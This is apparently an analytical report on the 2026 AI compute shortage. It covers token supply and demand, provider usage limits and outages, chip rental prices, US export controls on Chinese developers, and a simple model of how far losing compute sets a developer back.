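The counts of copies are less certain, because they depend on an inference chip that the leading developer would design itself. Dean gives it 90 times the memory bandwidth of a B200, in a package the size of 60 H100s. If the developer used B200s with the same total arithmetic speed, it would have less than half the bandwidth, and so could run fewer than half as many copies at the same speed (own arithmetic). Dean describes these later parts of the forecast as far more conditional on the scenario's rapid progress than the estimates of chip production.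 The counts also don't measure whether any of the copies could do a researcher's job.

### Did the world have too few tokens?

The supply figures appear to exceed estimates of actual use. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, a figure that probably includes prompts. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI concludes that the Blackwell chips could have processed all of these tokens running K2.6, at least with short and medium prompts.

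The margin may be much wider, because Epoch AI's supply figures count only output, while the 5 billion tokens per second probably include prompts. If prompts were eight times as long as answers, worldwide output was about 560 million tokens per second, and the Blackwell chips could have produced 36 times as much. Even with 128,000-token prompts, they could have produced about 13 times as much (own arithmetic).

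Yet providers were turning customers away within months. Part of the explanation is that the estimate assumes every rack serves users around the clock with a mid-sized model. Developers also train and experiment on these chips, and many of the chips belong to companies that use them for other things, such as ranking social media feeds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's operating AI compute at only 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Customers wanted those two companies' largest models, often with long contexts and during the same working hours. The shortage was therefore mainly of capacity to run frontier models at busy times, which a worldwide total of tokens doesn't show.

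Heavy use by programmers could also absorb the apparent surplus. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily matched Meta's rate, they would need 200 million output tokens per second. At the Apple limit, they would need 4 billion, eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce with 128,000-token prompts. However, that limit is a spending cap, and most engineers probably use much less.

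Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens processed has grown around 10-fold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year, and demand would overtake supply in a little over three years even if supply started out 36 times larger (own arithmetic).

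OpenAI's traffic fits this trend. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, use of its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. At that rate, use would grow six- to ninefold in a year (own arithmetic). On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, weekly token use quadrupled between January and March.

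These figures don't show what demand would be for the same model at the same price. They count every token equally, whether it comes from a small model summarizing search results or a frontier model working on a large program, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. Epoch AI therefore treats the comparison as only suggestive. Providers' behaviour in 2026 is stronger evidence that capacity fell short of demand.

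### Limits and outages in 2026

Anthropic had the most visible trouble. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and its service began to fail frequently in mid-February. In the 90 days to 8 April, Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time, which means it was down for almost 23 hours, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that software companies commonly promise (own arithmetic). Faulty software can also cause outages, so the figure doesn't measure the shortage of chips alone, but Anthropic was also rationing use at the time.

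In late March, Anthropic reduced how many tokens subscribers could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when the working days of Europe and the American east coast overlap. It also temporarily doubled the allowance outside busy hours, as The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports. The extra allowance costs the provider little because it moves work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. One programmer complained of reaching a limit in about 45 minutes after weeks without reaching it.

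Other providers used different methods. The coding tool Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas in March. OpenAI began charging business customers of its coding agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message, and adjusted its cheaper Plus plan to favour many short sessions over a few intensive ones. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced new limits for its programming assistant Copilot on 10 April and stopped accepting new subscriptions to it ten days later.

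OpenAI freed chips for coding and business products by closing Sora. The app and web versions were due to go offline on 26 April, and the API in September. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was making "some very tough trades" about projects it could not pursue because it lacked compute.

The limits began to loosen in May. Anthropic permanently doubled how much users of Claude Code, its coding agent, could do in any five-hour window (Vonk, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, 2026). A week later it temporarily raised the weekly limit by 50%, and it later extended that offer four times. The offer excludes free users and businesses that pay by usage (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

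Anthropic was still short of capacity in August. When it announced the fourth extension, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. The permanent increase, which took effect on 14 September, was 25% (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*). If Anthropic measured that from the standard limit, subscribers got a sixth less than during the promotion, but still more than in the spring (own arithmetic).

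By November the company could be more generous with its limits. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic reset paying subscribers' used-up limits for free after faults in its system had overcounted usage. It offered further resets for its Fable models when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

### Rents and supply deals

Chip rental prices reflect the shortage that providers face. An hour on a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 in April, up 48% from $2.75 in February, according to an index from the data company Ornn. Part of that rise was a recovery from an earlier drop. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. If February was the low point, the April price was only about 14% above January's (own arithmetic).

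Rents then rose much further. By October, the H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H100 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites Ornn's data as published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Russian report attributes different increases to the same firm, ranging from 9% for the A100 to 143% for the H200. Asianet Newsable gives exactly that range when comparing current rents with what steady depreciation over six years would predict, so the Russian site may have confused the two comparisons.

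The direction of prices is clearer than their level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Contract terms tightened as prices rose. CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out AI chips, raised prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

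Large developers responded by signing multibillion-dollar supply deals. In April, Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, nearly a fifth of it due by the end of 2026, and said that Google would invest $40 billion to help it meet its needs. It also agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Elon Musk's xAI built and SpaceX now owns. The site added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

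Such deals can't indefinitely move existing chips to the companies with the fastest-growing demand. In a simple example from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

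The first signs of a surplus appeared in late November 2026. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its hourly price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s, because Anthropic reportedly did not intend to renew its lease. SpaceX offered them at around $5 an hour, below the $6.53 that Ornn reported for recent transactions.

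Both reports come from a note that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sent to its clients. Neither company has confirmed the end of the lease, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%* reports that Anthropic's executives had told analysts the agreement would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027, while Musk says Anthropic will probably stay and wants another ten gigawatts. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December.

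Analysts disagree about what the price cut means. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees SpaceX's cut as an early warning of a glut, and expects new American curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free more capacity. New Street Research, an investment research firm, replies that SpaceX only brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in an autumn interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that demand still exceeded supply.

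New Street Research's interpretation fits the prices better. Even $10 an hour is about two and a half times the April price for a Blackwell chip in Ornn's index (own arithmetic), although an asking price for a small cluster is not strictly comparable with the index. The shortage seems to have eased for older chips and short leases, but not ended.

### Did rationing limit capability or only access?

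Providers cut peripheral products and low-priced usage first. OpenAI closed a video generator but kept its coding tools. Anthropic limited subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, but kept selling to customers who pay per token. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products and API. GitHub stopped accepting new Copilot users to protect existing ones.

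Most of those affected could still use the best models, but for less time or at different hours. Copilot users who reached the new limits had to wait or switch to another model. Access to Anthropic's strongest models also depended on the plan. Under an offer that ended on November 17, subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could spend up to half of their weekly limit on the Fable models. API customers could pay for the same models by the token whenever the service was running.

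None of these cases suggests that a provider replaced its best model with a weaker one for everybody because it lacked chips, so the 2026 shortage mainly limited access. For users of agents, however, a limit on tokens can also limit what the model can do. A subscriber whose allowance runs out after 45 minutes can't complete a task that takes the agent five hours, even though the model is capable of it.

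The shortage could also affect the models themselves, though more slowly, if a developer cuts experiments to protect its service. Friar's remark about abandoned projects suggests that OpenAI did this to some extent, but she didn't say which projects. Patel and Kantrowitz discussed another possibility, that a developer could keep its strongest model for its own research instead of selling it. Outsiders would then be unable to use the most capable model, but the model itself would be no less capable.

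### Whether smaller models make up for the shortage

Epoch AI doubts that a compute shortage would price ordinary users out of AI, because smaller models will soon match today's large ones. Providers could then reserve their largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as programming. In a September 2026 report cited in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

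That is faster than demand has grown. If people used ten times as many tokens each year but accepted last year's quality, serving them all would cost about a quarter less (own arithmetic). Smaller models don't account for the whole fall in cost, since cheaper chips and lower profit margins would also reduce it. Even so, people who want help with simple tasks such as an email or a translation are unlikely to go without it for long.

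The argument is weaker for customers who want the best model available. In May 2026, K2.6 was the strongest open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it scored about as high as GPT-5 had in August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5. A customer could avoid the shortage by using a model that was about nine months behind, and its tokens cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-5.5's. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Claude Opus 4.6 for the company's agent. When Anthropic's outages became too frequent, he switched to a model from OpenAI, which was also short of chips, rather than to an open model.

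## Chinese developers under US export controls

Since October 2022, Chinese developers have been unable to legally buy the best AI chips at any price, whereas Western customers who ran into usage limits in 2026 could usually wait or pay more. China is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens to an AI industry that is denied hardware.

The export controls have serious flaws as an experiment on the effects of a chip shortage. There is no China without controls for comparison, and AI was changing quickly for other reasons while the rules took effect. Chinese companies also obtained many of the restricted chips, so the results can show what the policy achieved as enforced, but they understate what a real lack of chips would do. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also kept out chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell, so US controls only partly explain the shortage.

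### The rules and their reversals

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia sold the slightly altered A800 and H800 instead until new rules blocked them in October 2023, then switched to the much slower H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which halted sales. It allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts China's H20 purchases by then at about 1.5 million. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds, and in January the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To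 China With Restrictions* (2026). By May, ten Chinese companies reportedly had permission to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Two days later, a new US rule extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. On 30 November Nvidia announced its own export limits and a tool to verify its chips' locations, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

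The first rules achieved little because Nvidia could design around them quickly. It blew electrical fuses on A100s it had already made, which slowed the links between chips but not their arithmetic, and sold the result as the A800. US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to develop a substitute and Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, according to CSIS. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rules until the following October. In that year China bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, by ChinaTalk's count, and had almost no reason to smuggle better chips.

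The reported count of 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says this covers the whole Hopper generation of chips, not just the H200. Even if the full amount came from the chips in Hong Kong, each would have sold for $4,000, a third of what China paid for an H20 (own arithmetic). Either the count is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in another quarter or has not yet made them.

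The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about five months on that many chips, and one the size of Kimi K3's about two and a half years (own arithmetic). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centres that share work, and that operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see.

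### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up the AI chips that Chinese companies obtain through every route and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. We calculated the shares in the last column ourselves.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
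| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A companion estimate, which works backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use, gave almost the same total. This lends the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The number of rented chips is the least certain figure because it comes from a simulation that includes a multiplier for unidentified data centres.

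Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000, mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer Blackwell chips in 2025. The alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 chips, and two of them account for about nine tenths of that (own arithmetic). In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has yet ruled on most of these allegations. The number of undetected cases is even less certain, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%.

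Published shares of China's compute differ partly because they use different totals. Epoch AI's estimate of about a third for smuggled chips leaves out chips rented abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's million rented chips lowers that share to about 23% (own arithmetic). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a similar estimate of 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The institute puts rented chips at 24%, well below ChinaTalk's 36%. By either account, smuggling and renting abroad, both of which Washington is now trying to stop, together supply about half of China's compute.

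China's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It is about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone had at that time, and less than half of what the five leading American developers had combined (own arithmetic). Dozens of Chinese developers share it with cloud services and other users.

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites a figure given in a Chinese government speech of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second for the country's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million for the three routes in the table that bring chips into China itself (own arithmetic). It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

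The gap between the United States and China is much wider in new production than in chips already installed. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, Huawei's output would add 6% to 14% to China's total (own arithmetic). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the share at 4% even under assumptions it describes as very generous to Huawei, and projects a fall to 2% in 2027.

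Admitting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would raise China's compute by about a fifth, because they have the same arithmetic speed as 600,000 H100s. That is at least as much as a year of Huawei's output would add on these estimates (own arithmetic).

### Training

Chinese developers have kept training large models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that they can do so on domestic chips, but most have preferred Nvidia's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared only in January 2024.

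The largest companies seem to have solved their chip shortage by renting chips abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. An engineer in Beijing can start and monitor a training run in Malaysia without slowing it, because the delays that slow training are those between chips in the same cluster. The delay in reaching rented chips from China is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that they suit large training runs. Distance matters more if a developer tries to combine clusters in two countries into one.

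DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known model that a lack of suitable chips may have delayed. DeepSeek was expected to release it in 2025 as the successor to its reasoning model R1, but two news organisations gave different reasons for the delay:

- **Financial Times:** DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the runs failed repeatedly. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.
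- **The Information:** Nvidia's H20s were in short supply after the US government restricted them in April 2025.

Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and both could be true, but they describe different problems. Failed runs on Ascend chips would mean DeepSeek had hardware but could not make it work reliably, which fits the complaints about Huawei's software that Blablová and Rahman collected. A lack of H20s would have hurt the launch more than the training, because the H20 is better suited to inference. R2's delay is therefore reasonable evidence that the shortage slowed DeepSeek, but it does not show which part of the shortage was responsible.

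The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors, which DeepSeek has not confirmed is genuine, also suggests a shortage of Ascends. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He estimated Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, to be shared among all AI companies in China, and expected the shortage to last around three years. At the speed that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for Ascend 950DTs, a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take DeepSeek 150 days with 16,000 chips and 12 days with 200,000 (own arithmetic).

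This makes small deliveries of Nvidia chips valuable. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, either company's chips could complete the same run in about ten weeks (own calculation). Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of that size with those used to train the GPT-4 generation of models, while American labs now use more than 100,000 chips.

The first reported effects of the November 2026 rule also concern new models. Zhipu did not release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, and the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. Since the rule took effect on 19 November, it may explain a longer delay better than the missed November release. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Chip distributors have told customers that they will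 not sell to companies that rent any computing power to Chinese businesses, which is stricter than the rule.

### Serving

Until 2025, Chinese companies were better equipped to serve users than to train models. Their 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to almost 1.8 million in memory bandwidth (own calculation). China's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents therefore understates its capacity to serve users. The loss of H20 supplies also hurt serving more than training.

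Huawei became the main alternative. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced the same day that its whole range of Ascend systems could run the model. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then contacted Huawei about new orders for its Ascend 950 chips, according to three Reuters sources cited in Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). Cloud and chip-rental companies also tried to secure supplies.

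Huawei could not make enough chips. According to Capacity, DeepSeek acknowledged that supply would remain limited until production increased, and expected the price of V4 Pro, the larger version, to fall significantly as production rose in the second half of 2026. This is the clearest link between the chip shortage and Chinese customers. DeepSeek had a finished model and a version that ran on domestic chips, but it lacked the hardware to lower the price. The forecast is the company's own and doesn't establish that the price later fell for that reason.

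US controls limit Huawei's output by restricting access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's Ascend processors, has to use older equipment. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Memory is now the tighter limit, according to Epoch AI. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its compute output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

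Renting chips abroad is less convenient for serving models than for training them. Another comment under ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas are a bigger obstacle than distance. A developer can send training text to Malaysia once, but a chatbot for users in China would have to send their conversations there constantly.

According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), China can concentrate enough chips on a few important projects, but its limited total supply restricts how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

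### Capability

Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek was roughly half a year behind, by CSIS's comparison. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, then the strongest open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, was about nine months behind. CSIS made a broad judgement and Epoch AI calculated a score, so the two figures don't show whether the gap widened.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

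The lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is only an indirect measure of the gap between China and the United States. Comparisons often use these models because outsiders can test them thoroughly and the leading Chinese developers publish many of theirs. But a Chinese company may keep a stronger model to itself, and not every open model is Chinese. American companies may also use their best models internally for months before selling them, so the time between two releases can differ from the time between the two achievements. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which may be why LongCat 2.0 looked weaker in third-party tests than in Meituan's own table.

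Even a perfect measurement of the gap between each side's best models would leave out how many people could use them, how long they had to wait and what they paid.

### Why a small gap does not prove a weak effect

One good model takes only a small part of a country's compute, so the small gap does not show that the controls have failed, although commentators often infer this. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 in 90 days would take about 7,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 0.3% of China's estimated total. If the final run uses a fifth of the development programme's compute, the programme would need about 1.4% of that total (own arithmetic). A country could lose most of its chips and still produce a few models of that size, as long as one developer could get enough of the rest. The first effects would be fewer competing programmes and worse service to users.

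Chip stockpiles and flaws in the first export rules also make the measured gap smaller than it would be if China had no access to foreign chips. Companies stocked up before the rules took effect in October 2022, and those chips remained useful long afterward. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as large a stock in mid-2022 as High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effect of the flawed first rules.

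Smuggled and rented chips further weaken the comparison. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, among other routes. If about half of China's compute comes from smuggled and rented chips, the small gap shows mainly that the controls leaked and is little evidence of how well Chinese developers would do without those chips.

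Distillation also lets Chinese developers benefit from computation done on American hardware, which narrows the gap with US developers but doesn't ease the chip shortage. CNAS (2026) argues that each new generation of US models that is distilled gives the Chinese AI industry lasting gains.

Skilled researchers would narrow the gap between Chinese and American developers under any export rules. DeepSeek's researchers studied and trained almost entirely in China, and its parent company had years of experience getting high performance from its own data centres. CSIS also reports that Western researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, so its technical advances were real. Without the controls, the same people might have matched or overtaken their American rivals. A nine-month gap could therefore mean that the controls greatly slowed a very strong industry or slightly slowed a weaker one.

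A lack of money would leave Chinese developers behind even if they could buy any chip. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites a Brookings commentary that lists tighter access to finance alongside export restrictions. MiniMax and Zhipu could not have matched Anthropic's clusters under any export rules, because their compute budgets are a small fraction of Anthropic's. Beijing also contributed to the shortage in 2026 by refusing to admit more H200 chips.

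The small gap shows that export controls, as enforced, have not kept Chinese developers years behind in the quality of their best models. The controls may still have a large effect on everything else, and their effect on model quality may grow once old chip stocks age and leaks close. Miller, an economic historian at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*, expects it to grow.

### The case that the controls bind

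Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, writes that Chinese companies face "severe constraints that keep them from pulling even with the United States". He says privileged access to chips is one important reason for the American lead, and sees China's rented data centres as evidence that its companies badly need Nvidia hardware. He cites estimates that these data centres supply a fifth of the computing power Chinese technology companies use for AI, and could have supplied a third in 2027. He expects the constraints "to get worse" after the November rule.

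CFR argues that Chinese demand grows quickly as models advance, while Huawei's output falls further behind Nvidia's even if it grows fast, so "the country's AI chip shortage will become more acute over time, not less". CFR therefore opposes H200 sales, which would give China computing power that Huawei cannot supply. If the transcript is genuine, Liang's reported request for 200,000 chips supports this argument better than most outside estimates do, since he had little reason to exaggerate his company's weakness to investors.

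Enforcement is the main uncertainty. Miller told the Wall Street Journal that the new rule would be a big shift "so long as there's at least half-hearted enforcement" (the article also appeared in Mint as *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*). The same article warns that the crackdown could start a rush to smuggle Malaysian chips into China. Foreign operators would then no longer be able to monitor chips that Chinese companies once rented legally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already lists trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

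### The case that they fail or help Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls mostly deprive American companies of a market. "China is right behind us. We're very, very close," he said in 2025, in remarks that Blablová and Rahman quote and dispute. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they have to buy Chinese ones, and their orders and engineers help Huawei improve its hardware and software. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, made a similar argument for licensing the H200, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

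Korea JoongAng Daily likewise writes that the November rule "could ultimately backfire by accelerating China's push for semiconductor self-sufficiency". The best evidence for this is the orders that followed V4's release. Capacity notes that no frontier-level model had validated Ascend chips at scale before then. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about the controls had eased and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

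Another objection is that the controls work but target the wrong thing. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that Chinese factories can use efficient open models to collect industrial data without the latest hardware. It concludes that "even successful controls on training compute may not prevent China from building AI advantages". In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan similarly describes China as "running several different AI races", with more emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical machines than on the most capable model. He lists limited compute among the reasons, so the controls may have helped push China in that direction.

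US export controls help Huawei by denying Chinese customers Nvidia chips, but they also limit how many chips Huawei can sell by denying China chipmaking machines and memory. Epoch AI expects those limits to hold until 2030. If Huawei or its suppliers overcome them sooner, the orders that now go unfilled would pay for a much larger Chinese chip industry.

When Washington allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, Beijing limited imports and encouraged companies to use domestic processors. This is the closest thing to a test of relaxing the controls, and it suggests that they were not the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips. China had also named hardware as a weakness in its national AI plan of 2017, five years before the first chip rules. The controls may have made self-sufficiency more urgent, but lifting some of them had not reversed the drive by 2026.

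## How far a loss of compute sets a developer back

A one-off loss of chips sets a developer back by a fairly fixed number of months, while slower growth puts it further behind its old trend every year. A fire or a seizure could take away half of a developer's chips without slowing deliveries of new ones. A lack of money or chip factories could slow only the growth in its number of chips.

### A one-off cut

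If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and methods improve by a factor of m, effective compute grows by c × m. After a cut by a factor of F, the developer regains its old level when (c × m) raised to the power of the delay equals F. Taking logarithms gives:

delay in years = ln(F) ÷ ln(c × m)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. A halving then costs 0.26 years, or about three months, and a tenfold cut costs about 10 months. The table shows how the delay changes if compute grows more slowly and methods still improve threefold (own arithmetic):

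| Yearly growth of compute | Delay from a halving | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 2.5-fold, the recent growth in chip sales | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1.4-fold | 6 months | 19 months |
| None | 8 months | 25 months |

If growth returns to its old rate, the developer reaches every later level of ability that many months late, and it can catch up with its original plan only by growing faster than before. If compute stops growing, the developer takes 25 months (2.1 years) just to regain its old level. By then, a developer that had kept growing 15-fold a year would have about 290 times as much effective compute (own arithmetic).

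These estimates rest on four assumptions. The final training run loses the same share of compute as the whole fleet. The developer's compute then grows at a constant yearly rate. Methods keep improving threefold a year even though the developer can run fewer experiments. A gain from methods is worth as much as an equal gain in compute, at any scale.

The growth rates are uncertain too. If methods improve only twofold a year, a tenfold cut in compute sets a developer back 12 months if its compute then grows fivefold a year, and 3.3 years if it doesn't grow. If methods improve sixfold a year, the setbacks are 8 and 15 months (own arithmetic). Public data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the fivefold trend may no longer describe the largest runs.

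A developer with enough warning can reduce the delay by training for longer. If its compute is halved, extending a three-month training run to six months cuts the delay from three months to a little over one (own arithmetic).

The fourth assumption matters most when compute stops growing. Many past improvements in methods helped large runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the danger with an extreme formula:

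capability = the smaller of (methods, compute) × compute

In this formula, once methods have caught up with compute, improving them further adds nothing until the developer gets more chips, so a developer whose compute was permanently cut tenfold would never recover. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs kept growing. In a long shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. The 2.1-year estimate falls between the delay for a developer that adapts well and the permanent setback for one that cannot recover.

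### Service suffers first, methods last

Losing serving capacity affects users at once, while losing training capacity affects them only when the next model comes out, and the developer may be able to delay that effect further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. Suppose a developer divides its chips evenly between serving and research, and uses a tenth of the research half for final runs. If it loses half of all its chips, it can keep the final runs at full size by cutting everything else by 53% instead of 50% (own arithmetic). The next model might then arrive on time and show little sign of the loss.

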